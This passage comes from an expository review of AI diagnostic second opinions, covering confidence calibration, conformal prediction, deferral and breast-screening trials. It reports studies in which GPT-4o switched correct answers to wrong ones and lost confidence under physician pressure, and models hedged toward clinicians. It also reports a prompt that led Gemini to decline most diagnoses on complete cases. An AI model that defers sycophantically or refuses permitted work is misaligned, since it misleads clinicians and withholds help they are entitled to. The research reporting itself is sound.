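New evidence seems to matter more than an instruction to disagree. Wang, Wang and Yang took 746 MedQA questions on which all eight agents agreed from the start. A devil's-advocate instruction alone did not change the majority answer to any of them. When the system also searched for texts that contradicted the agreed answer and showed them to the agents, the agents abandoned 14–27% of the wrong answers and 3–6% of the right ones over three sets of questions.

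Even so, the agents kept most of their wrong answers. When they saw the contradicting texts with a neutral instruction, they abandoned about 12 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers and 23 of the 646 right ones. A system that automatically accepted every change would therefore lose more correct answers than it could fix. A change is more useful as a warning that the original answer may be wrong, since about a third of the abandoned answers were wrong, compared with 13% of all the unanimous ones.

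### Showing the minority view to the clinician

A system could also leave disagreements for the clinician to settle. Zhu, Gu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians how the agents voted, the dissenters' reasons and any contradictions that remain. Wang, Wang and Yang propose sending the record of dissent with each case their system declines to answer. Neither team tested whether clinicians make better decisions with this information.

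The votes recorded by Nguyen and colleagues give some idea of what clinicians would see. When the first votes split two to one, the dissenter was right on 28–33% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. The majority was right on 40–61%, and none of the three agents was right on the rest. A lone dissent is therefore worth reading, but the clinician should also be free to reject both answers.

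The display should show the reasons the agents gave before the discussion, because an agent that dissented and later gave way may no longer defend its original view. It should also label any agent instructed to disagree. Such an agent would object even to a correct answer, so its objection is not a sign of doubt, and only the evidence it offers can help the clinician.

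## Reporting uncertainty and passing cases to a human

An AI system that reports a probability for each diagnosis can partly disagree with a clinician, or agree while warning of another possibility. Suppose a clinician suspects pneumonia, and the model puts pneumonia at 55% and a clot in the lung at 40%. The model also ranks pneumonia first, but the clinician has good reason to check for a clot. When the model is too uncertain to be useful, the software can pass the case to a human instead of answering, which is called deferral.

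Reporting uncertainty and passing cases to a human both require a confidence figure that falls when the model is likely to be wrong. Once a model has read a clinician's opinion, its stated confidence might not fall in those cases.

### Confidence after persuasion

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate its confidence from 0 to 100 each time it answered. In one experiment, the prompt described the physician as right in all nine earlier cases and stated how certain the clinical evidence was. The table gives GPT-4o's average confidence in cases the prompt labeled high-risk.

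| Certainty stated in the prompt | Confidence when GPT-4o was wrong | Confidence when GPT-4o was right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| 70% | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| 95% | 91.5 | 92.0 |

In the last row, nobody could have used GPT-4o's confidence figures to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. The figures depended far more on the number in the prompt than on whether the answer was correct. Some of the wrong answers were probably mistakes it would have made anyway, but in that condition the physician also led GPT-4o to change 15.6% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

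Confidence differed more between right and wrong answers when the physician gave a sound argument, but this may be because the model was more confident when it agreed with the physician. With an attending physician, GPT-4o's confidence averaged 94.9 when it was right and 83.4 when it was wrong, a gap of 11.5 points, compared with 2.1 points without the argument. The argument always supported the correct answer, so every right answer also agreed with the physician. If agreement explains the wider gap, a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis would make the model more confident in the error.

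The model should therefore state its probabilities along with its independent answer, so that the software can lock both.

A later change in these probabilities can be justified, since a clinician's belief can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, allows for this by comparing a model's probabilities under three conditions: with no outside opinion, with a third party's belief, and with the user's belief. If the user's belief shifts the probabilities more than the third party's does, the extra shift is a sign of sycophancy.

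### Comparing the signals

A model's confidence scores should be calibrated and should discriminate between right and wrong answers. They are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. They discriminate well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, which the AUROC measures. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

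Software can obtain a confidence figure in several ways:

| Signal | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model rates its own answer | One more call, or an extra line in the answer |
| Token probabilities | The software reads how probable the model considered each word or word fragment it wrote | Access to the model's internal scores, which some suppliers withhold |
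| Agreement among samples | The software runs the case several times and counts the answers | About 10 to 20 separate calls |
| Conformal prediction | A threshold set on past cases turns a confidence score into a list of diagnoses | Past cases with known diagnoses |

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared these signals in ten open models on 1,810 medical exam questions. Agreement among ten sampled answers, measured by entropy, performed best overall, even with small models. Entropy is zero when all the answers match and rises as they spread out. Token probabilities and stated confidence mostly did poorly on both calibration and discrimination, although stated confidence improved with model size.

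A model's accuracy did not reliably indicate how good its confidence figures were. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the smallest model answered only about half of the questions correctly, but its confidence figures were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4.1, tested separately, was about 90% accurate in both cardiology and gastroenterology, with similar calibration, but its confidence figures separated right from wrong answers better in cardiology (AUROC 0.90) than in gastroenterology (0.75). Some of that gap may be chance, because each specialty had only about 15 wrong answers, but a hospital should still check a confidence signal in each specialty that will use it.

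Running every case ten times may be too slow or expensive. Testoni and Calixto instead measured the length of two reasoning models' written reasoning and counted the questions and uses of "Wait" in it. A simple formula combining these measures did almost as well as ten samples. But frequent use of "Wait" was associated with errors in one model and with correct answers in the other, so each model needs its own formula.

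A model's stated confidence may also be more accurate if the prompt doesn't present the answer as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were better calibrated and less confident when the prompt presented an answer as the user's. Sycophancy alone would have made them more confident. Hospital software could therefore send the locked answer to the model in a new call and ask how likely it is to be correct. Calling it "a proposed answer" would avoid attributing it to a clinician who never gave it.

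### Conformal prediction, step by step

A single percentage can be hard to act on. Conformal prediction instead produces a list of diagnoses that should include the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The steps below adapt a worked example by Testoni and Calixto.

1. Collect 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, and run the model 20 times on each.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the share of runs that gave the correct diagnosis. If 17 of the 20 runs were right, the score is 0.15.
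3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. Run the model 20 times on a new patient and score every diagnosis in the same way. List each one that scores 0.65 or less, which means that at least 7 of the 20 runs gave it.

If the runs give a clot 11 times, pneumonia 7 times and heart failure twice, the scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90. The list contains a clot and pneumonia. A longer list means more uncertainty, and a one-item list that differs from the clinician's diagnosis is a clear disagreement.

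The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranking. If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 99 past cases, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It will be among the lowest 90, and so on the list, with probability 90%. In general,

P(correct diagnosis is on the list) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the hospital has chosen, here 10%. The share of lists that contain the correct diagnosis is called coverage.

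Testoni and Calixto tested the method on three models with a 90% target.

| Model | Coverage | Average length of list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |

Llama's lists were short because its runs usually gave the same answer, including when that answer was wrong. On almost 5% of the questions, none of its 20 runs gave the correct answer, so counting runs could not recover it.

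### When the past cases contained no opinion

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so coverage can be much lower for one disease than another. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can also fail when the images or the mix of diagnoses change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a kidney-disease model's coverage fell from 97% to 22% when researchers applied the model to a different patient population. Two similar models returned a single answer for almost every patient in that population, and that answer was wrong about three-quarters of the time.

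A clinician's opinion can break the guarantee even if the patients stay the same. Suppose the patient in the example has a clot, but the clinician adds "I think this is pneumonia" to the prompt. The runs might now give pneumonia 15 times and a clot 5 times. The clot's score would rise to 0.75, so the clot would drop off the list. The hospital set its threshold using cases without opinions, so the threshold isn't adjusted for their effect.

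Hu and Su (2026) measured this effect in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, using general-knowledge and science questions. They set the threshold while four small open models answered alone, then showed the models invented messages in which other AI models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other models all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

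These figures suggest a problem that routine monitoring could miss. Suppose clinicians are right in 80% of cases and affect coverage as much as the invented messages did. Overall coverage would be 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%, which is on target. The hospital would see nothing wrong, although the list would omit the correct diagnosis in about a quarter of cases where the clinician was wrong.

Hu and Su restored 90% coverage by setting the threshold on questions that included the misleading messages. The lists then grew from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, which leaves little useful information. Keeping the clinician's opinion out of the model's input avoids this increase, and the original threshold remains valid as long as the patients are similar to those used to set it.

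### Deciding which cases to pass on

The simplest form of deferral sends a case to a human whenever the AI's confidence is below a set level. Raising the level lowers the error rate on the cases the AI still answers, but leaves more work for clinicians. Researchers plot this trade-off as a risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" instead means the share of cases that the AI answers itself.

A low error rate on the cases an AI answers does not guarantee better care overall. For example, out of 1,000 cases, an AI might be confident about 600 and wrong in 3% of them, and unsure about the other 400 and wrong in 30%. If it answered every case, it would make 138 errors. If it passed the 400 to clinicians and they got 25% wrong, the total would fall to 118, but if they got 35% wrong, it would rise to 158. Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for clinicians, so a rule for passing on cases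 has to consider the error rates of both.

Methods known as learning to defer train the system to make this comparison. Ideally, it passes on a case when

P(clinician wrong) + cost of the clinician's time < P(AI wrong),

with the cost expressed on the same scale as the errors. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, was an early medical version. It learned from past cases that included the AI's confidence score, a clinician's reading and the true outcome, but it did not need the images. For each range of scores, it estimated whether following the AI or the clinician gave better results. In a retrospective test on UK breast screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual process with two human readers, at the same rate of missed cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

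For such a rule to work, the training records must contain opinions that the AI and the clinician formed independently. If the AI's score reflects the clinician's view, or the clinician saw the AI's answer first, the system cannot learn which of them is better at which cases. After training, if a clinician's opinion makes the AI more confident in a mistake they share, the system may keep a case that it should have passed on.

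### Mammograms that the AI read alone

Breast screening suits deferral because most mammograms are normal and many programmes have two radiologists read each one. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed that an AI should classify the exams on which its confidence was high and refer the rest to a radiologist.

Verboom, Kroes and colleagues tested a similar design on Dutch screening data in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (*Radiology*, 2025). They used more than 41,000 exams of women in Utrecht from 2003 to 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. They chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

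The AI gave each exam a score for the probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. The best measure was the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when the probability is near 50% and lowest when it is near 0% or 100%. If the uncertainty was high, two radiologists read the exam. Otherwise, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

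*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* also reports how two simpler designs compared.

| Design | Exams that radiologists read | Women recalled per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| AI sends only its highest scores to radiologists | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |
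| AI decides everything | 0% | 52.8 | Similar |

The uncertainty measure accounted for most of the saving. It also identified the exams that the AI read well. The AUROC was 0.96 when the AI was certain and 0.87 when it was not. Cancer was about as common in the certain group as in the uncertain one, so the AI was not just picking out normal exams.

The design would have missed one cancer that screening had found. The AI gave that exam a low score and classified its result as certain. The first radiologist had also judged the exam normal. The woman was recalled only because the second radiologist disagreed and a further human review (arbitration) supported the recall.

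This design divides the work between the AI and radiologists, so neither gives the other a second opinion. No radiologist checks the AI when it is confident but wrong, and radiologists read the uncertain exams without its help. Radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams that the AI found uncertain, Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

The AI alone would also have made 19% of the recall decisions, although RSNA notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The paper, as quoted in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, suggests a more cautious version in which the AI decides alone only when it is certain the risk is low. All the data came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The study was retrospective, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they saw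 only the harder exams.

### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

A language model can be uncertain because the record lacks something important. The most useful reply may then be to request a test, but models often give a firm diagnosis anyway.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that makes the model list the evidence it has and the evidence that is missing, then judge whether it has enough to answer. If it doesn't, the prompt tells it not to give a definite diagnosis or treatment. Four models each answered 300 questions with this prompt and with an ordinary one. Many of the questions were missing clinically relevant details.

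GPT-5.4-nano judged the answers and labelled one overconfident if it was definite despite insufficient or contradictory information and did not acknowledge the problem. A separate test measured how many correct diagnoses the models lost on cases with complete information.

| Model | Overconfident answers, ordinary → new prompt | Change in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% → 27.0% | −2 points |
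| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% → 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% → 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% → 50.7% | −58 points |

Overall, the share of answers that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%. But Gemini declined to diagnose 82% of the complete cases, which would make it almost useless as a second opinion. Another AI model scored the diagnoses, and clinicians did not check the scores, so the exact losses are uncertain.

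The measured safety gain also depends on which model judges the answers. Across all four models, overconfident answers fell by 24.7 points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and by 13.1 when Claude Sonnet 5 was. Clinicians reviewed 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and Claude had called safe, and they agreed with Claude on all of them, so the smaller estimate is probably closer to the truth.

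Letting the models withhold an answer evidently matters a great deal, because the headings in the prompt were not enough to produce the improvement. When Afrasyab kept the headings but told the models to commit to an answer, 79.8% of the answers were overconfident, compared with 46.7% under the ordinary prompt on the same questions.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, similarly found that adding an option to abstain from multiple-choice medical questions generally increased models' uncertainty much more than removing key facts did. Part of this increase may be an artefact, since an extra option gives the model one more answer to spread its probability over. Still, if a model's uncertainty depends more on the available options than on the missing facts, it does not reliably indicate whether the evidence is sufficient.

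Afrasyab's experiment did not include clinicians' opinions, so it cannot show whether the prompt reduces deference. The prompt might help a model report that the record does not support the clinician's diagnosis, but it might also give the model a polite way to avoid disagreeing.

### Showing uncertainty to clinicians

There is less evidence on whether uncertainty figures help clinicians than on how to calculate them. The trial of behavioural nudges described earlier showed that accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's advice can improve physicians' decisions. It did not show that displaying a model's own confidence would have the same effect. A display that shows 92 for both right and wrong answers could make clinicians trust the wrong ones more.

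The display should therefore use a signal that the hospital has checked against its own cases, and label it with what it measures. "The model gave this diagnosis in 11 of 20 runs" is more accurate than "55% likely", because a model can repeat the same mistake in most of its runs. Clinicians may also need to see the alternatives, since they cannot tell from a low figure alone what else to check.

### When hedging is deference

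A model can defer to a clinician without changing its diagnosis. It might first call a clot likely and then, after the clinician objects, call it "possible" and pneumonia "also reasonable". A test that records only the final diagnosis would not detect this change.

The confidence figures from Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happens. In their experiment with disagreeing physicians, some messages named no alternative to GPT-4o's correct answer. When one physician disagreed in this way, GPT-4o kept every answer, with an average confidence of 88.2. When three disagreed, it kept about 90% of its answers, and its average confidence fell to 84.6. The changed answers could account for the whole drop only if their confidence averaged about 51, far lower than any average in the earlier table. GPT-4o had therefore probably become less sure of many correct answers that it kept, although nobody had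 given it new evidence.

Even a mathematically correct adjustment can hide a useful disagreement. Suppose that a patient has either a clot or pneumonia, and the model's independent estimate is 70% for a clot. A clinician who is right 80% of the time, independently of the model, says that it is pneumonia. Combining the two opinions gives a 63% chance of pneumonia:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

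If the model reports this combined figure, it appears to agree with the clinician. A clinician who mistakes the figure for an independent opinion and combines it with their own will count their view twice and end up 87% sure of pneumonia. With the model's original estimate, the same clinician would be 63% sure and have much more reason to test for a clot.

The software should therefore display the model's original probabilities even if the model later softens its wording. Hospitals can also detect this kind of deference by rerunning cases with the clinician's opinion included, as suggested earlier, and comparing the model's probabilities and how often it declines to answer with and without that opinion. If a model rates the evidence as sufficient when it works alone but insufficient once a clinician disagrees, missing evidence is unlikely to be the reason for the change.

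## AI as a separate reader in breast screening

Breast screening has the most complete evidence on what happens to an AI's independent opinion. Where a programme already uses two readers, an AI can replace one or join as a third. Medical records later show which women had cancer, so researchers can check who was right when the AI and the humans disagreed.

### Double reading and arbitration

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two trained readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where one or more readers make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall. Screening programmes in Germany and Sweden hold a similar review, called a consensus meeting.

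The two human reads are often not independent. In four of the five NHS screening services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

Screening misses some cancers. Those diagnosed after a normal screen but before the next one is due are called interval cancers, and those found at the next screen are called next-round cancers. Many of these cancers were not visible earlier. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw possible signs of cancer in 37 cases.

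Evaluators need later diagnoses to judge an AI that disagrees with human readers. If the AI flags a mammogram and the readers dismiss the flag, the flag looks like a false alarm unless a cancer is diagnosed later.

### Where the AI can fit in

A reader's opinion cannot influence an AI that receives only images, so the AI's read is independent at any stage of the process. The human reads are independent of it only if the software hides the AI's result until each reader has recorded a decision.

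| Role | What the AI does | Do humans first read without its result? |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Replaces one of the two humans | Yes, if the software hides it until arbitration |
| Additional reader | Reads as well as the two humans | Yes, if the software hides it until the extra review |
| Triage | Decides how many humans read the mammogram | Only if the software hides the risk score |
| Decision support | Marks suspicious areas while a human reads | No |

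A programme can combine these roles. The Dutch design described earlier is a form of triage because the AI decides alone when its uncertainty is low. In the other designs covered here, humans always make the final decision.

### The NHS arbitration study

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested how arbitration works when one of the two opinions comes from an AI. They took mammograms, mostly from 2016, from 50,000 women at two London centres. Excluding those that the AI could not process or that lacked clear records left 45,602 women. Google built the AI and employed several of the researchers.

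The study compared two versions of double reading for the same women:

1. In the human version, the researchers used the original decisions of both readers.
2. In the AI version, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's.
3. They applied each centre's own rules to decide which cases needed arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.
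4. Working in pairs, 22 accredited readers arbitrated these cases, making 8,732 decisions in total.

The arbitrators looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one before they saw the two readings. In the AI version, they then saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, so they knew which reading was the AI's.

The researchers counted all 723 cancers diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. The original screening had found 352, another 136 were interval cancers, and the remaining 235 were next-round cancers.

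| After arbitration | Two humans | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer whom arbitrators or readers recalled | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer whom they did not recall | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| All women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cases that needed arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The figures in the first row are low because about half of the cancers emerged only after the screening round. The AI version was non-inferior on the first two measures, meaning the researchers could rule out that it was more than 5 percentage points worse on either.

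Using AI as a separate reader also cut the number of human screening reads by 46%, counting the double reads still needed for women whose images the AI could not process. But arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read, total reading time still fell by 44% at the first centre and 36% at the second.

### The cancers that arbitrators overruled

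Before arbitration, the AI version looked much better at finding cancers early. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged, then the share still flagged after arbitration.

| Type of cancer | Two humans | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the original screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Next-round | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

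One human reader and the AI together flagged about 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 51 for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these totals to 31 and 21, which cut the human-AI pair's lead from 73 cancers to 10. Warren and colleagues concluded that using the AI as second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged for recall. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers; another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were next-round cancers.

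But the arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or about 25 for every cancer they wrongly dismissed. Recalling every woman the AI flagged would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. Even then, further tests might not have found all 93 cancers, since some may have been too small to detect at the time.

The AI's boxes give a better idea of how many good opinions were lost. Researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women:

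| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong area | 36 |

In the last group, the AI correctly recommended recall but marked the wrong area, so an arbitrator who examined that area had good grounds to dismiss the recommendation. The clearest losses are the 44 women in the first two rows.

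### Why they overruled it

Earlier mammograms probably account for some of these decisions. About 75% of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram available, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the AI version. The arbitrators said the earlier image affected their decision in about two-thirds of the cases where they had one. They may have been reassured when a suspicious area had not changed, and they knew the AI did not look at earlier images.

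False marks may also have made the AI less convincing. It drew an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place per woman among the 93, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. The display did not show the AI's confidence or the type of abnormality it had found. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said it flagged too many calcifications, which are small, often harmless deposits of calcium. Most said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before.

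These results do not prove that the arbitrators discounted the AI because it was an AI. In the human version, they also dismissed 59% of the interval and next-round cancers that a reader had flagged, compared with 75% in the AI version. The AI may have flagged cancers that were harder for people to see. The arbitrators also knew their decisions would not affect any patient, which may have changed how cautious they were.

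### What simulations leave out

Kelly and colleagues tested the same AI on past mammograms from 115,973 women at the five NHS services. By itself, the AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers that emerged within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It would also have recalled more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

They then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. The number of cancers detected rose by 18–20%, depending on the arbitration rule, and reading time fell by 32%. Arbitrations rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. But this part of the research collected no new decisions from human readers, as Xi and Golden explain in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026), so no arbitrator could reject the cancers that only the AI had flagged. When Warren and colleagues included real arbitrators, one human reader and the AI detected 7.8 cancers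 per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance.

The estimate of time saved is more robust. It again assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read, but arbitrations would have to take about 25 times as long to cancel the saving. However, some services let radiographers do ordinary reads but not arbitrations, so the AI could save radiographers time while giving radiologists more work.

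Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI on 9,266 new mammograms at 12 London sites without using its results in patients' care. They had set its recall threshold using older data, and it initially flagged 11–12% of women for recall, compared with 4–5% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they adjusted the threshold, and the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. An AI can therefore send far more cases to arbitration than a test on old mammograms would suggest.

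### Adding the AI after two humans

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, which used a different AI as an additional reader for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Two humans read each mammogram and settled any disagreement without seeing the AI's result. The software released that result only when the AI recommended recalling a woman the humans had cleared. Human readers then reviewed the case again.

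The reviewers assessed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found cancer in 11. Routine reading had already found 106 cancers, so the AI raised the total by 10.4%. Four of the 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration, so the AI's later flag gave them another chance at a diagnosis.

Reviewers did not recall 1,290 women, most often because the mammogram had not changed noticeably since the last one (54%) or because the marked area looked benign (30%). Nearly two-thirds of all reviews took 30 seconds or less. That may be enough time to identify an obvious false alarm, but the three-year follow-up needed to count missed cancers is not yet available.

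The extra review increased reading work by 6% and recalls by 11%. De Vries and colleagues estimate that reading work could instead fall by up to 31% if the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both saw no reason for a recall. They simulated this replacement, so the 31% is a projection, unlike the 11 extra cancers, which were observed.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a similar design on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, without seeing the AI's result. Any case that either radiologist or the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see what the AI had marked.

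| Cases that only the AI flagged | GEMINI | Lehnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,345 | 861 |
| Recalled | 55 (4%) | 149 (17%) |
| Cancers found | 11 | 10 |
| Cancers per 100 reviews | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The German reviewers recalled a far larger share of the women but found only slightly more cancers per 100 reviews. This could mean that the stricter reviewers in Aberdeen missed few cancers, although the two studies used different AI products and thresholds.

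The cancers that only the AI found in Germany were also less dangerous than average. All nine invasive ones were of a relatively slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Some of those 13 would have been missed if the AI had replaced a radiologist instead of being added as a third reader.

A higher threshold can make each flag more useful. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German "safety net" that prompts radiologists to reconsider highly suspicious mammograms they have judged normal. It activated in only 1.5% of 260,739 exams. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 9 per 100 alerts. The comparison with the table is not quite fair, because a second radiologist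 might have found some of these cancers anyway.

### Whether reviewers discount the AI

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI read mammograms from 54,991 women, and a consensus meeting decided which of the flagged women to recall. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the meeting recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist.

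Multiplying these figures gives about 1.0 cancer per 100 AI flags and 0.5 per 100 flags from a single radiologist. The AI's flags led to more cancer diagnoses per flag, even though the meeting acted on them less than a third as often.

The radiologists may therefore have demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's opinion. Or the AI's flags may have been easier to sort, with many obvious false alarms and a few obvious cancers. Following up the women whom the radiologists decided not to recall at the meeting would help to distinguish these explanations. If many of those flagged by the AI later develop cancer, the radiologists were probably too quick to dismiss its flags.

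Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested the effect of the AI label. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes drawn by a first reader, who was either the AI or one of five other radiologists. The researchers chose the first reader at random and, in half of the cases, told the second reader who it was. The boxes looked the same whether the AI or a radiologist had drawn them.

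Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. They rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms involving harmless large calcifications, but only 21% of those involving benign masses. The AI's errors may therefore have been easier to recognise.

The second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from a human. They knew that the AI was the first reader in only seven of these 13 cases, so distrust of AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Poorly placed boxes, or cancers that people find hard to see, could have made the AI's opinion less convincing even when the second readers didn't know its source.

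Sossavi and colleagues report that second readers' error-correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they were told who had made the first read. In the abstract, they attribute this to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the comparison in the results section seems to include human first readers too. The rates also do not match the paper's table of outcomes, in which second readers corrected 213 errors in 1,760 readings, or 12.1%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

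Despite greater scepticism towards the AI, final decisions were correct less often when it read first (80.8% of readings) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. The experiment had a far higher share of cancers than ordinary screening, and readers had no earlier mammograms. Both differences could affect how readers respond.

### MASAI and EDITH

The largest completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening, Sweden's MASAI, used the AI for both triage and decision support. One radiologist read mammograms with an AI risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The control group had standard double reading.

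Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the control group, and AI support reduced reading work by 44%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In the final results, published in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The AI-supported process was therefore non-inferior on this measure, and the extra detection was not accompanied by more missed cancers.

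MASAI is strong evidence that AI can improve screening, but it did not test having radiologists and AI read mammograms independently. The radiologists could see the AI's marks, and most mammograms had no second human reader. Showing the marks early may have helped radiologists notice cancers that an arbitration panel would later have dismissed, but it may also have led them to overlook cancers that the AI missed. Separating these effects would require a trial that randomly varies when radiologists see the AI's result.

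The UK's EDITH trial will come closer to this comparison. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes a plan to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The researchers will randomly assign each clinic day to one of three procedures:

- **Standard screening:** two humans read each mammogram.
- **AI as second reader:** a human reads first, and the AI then looks for cancers that the human may have missed.
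- **AI triage:** the AI rates the risk first. One human reads low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones, with the AI's rating available to them.

Human arbitrators review disagreements and every mammogram with a very high AI score, so an ordinary reader cannot dismiss a high-scoring mammogram alone. The trial will compare each AI procedure with standard screening. Comparing the two AI procedures would not isolate the effect of hiding the AI's result, because they also differ in how many humans read each mammogram.

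The researchers consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful improvement. GEMINI's additional reader found about that many, but the AI second reader in the NHS arbitration study added only about 0.2 per 1,000 after arbitration. If EDITH's arbitrators overrule the AI as often, its second-reader procedure could fall well short of one extra cancer per 1,000, even if the AI performs well.

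Recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals in November 2026, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The registration lists November 2028 as the end of enrolment. The researchers will report the main results before they have counted interval cancers, because counting those will take at least three more years of follow-up.

### What applies to text-based diagnosis

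Keeping the AI's read independent is easier in breast screening than with written records, because the software can send the AI just the four images. Letting the AI compare these with earlier images could address one of the arbitrators' main objections without showing it anyone's opinion. By contrast, giving a language model a patient's earlier notes would also give it earlier clinicians' diagnoses.

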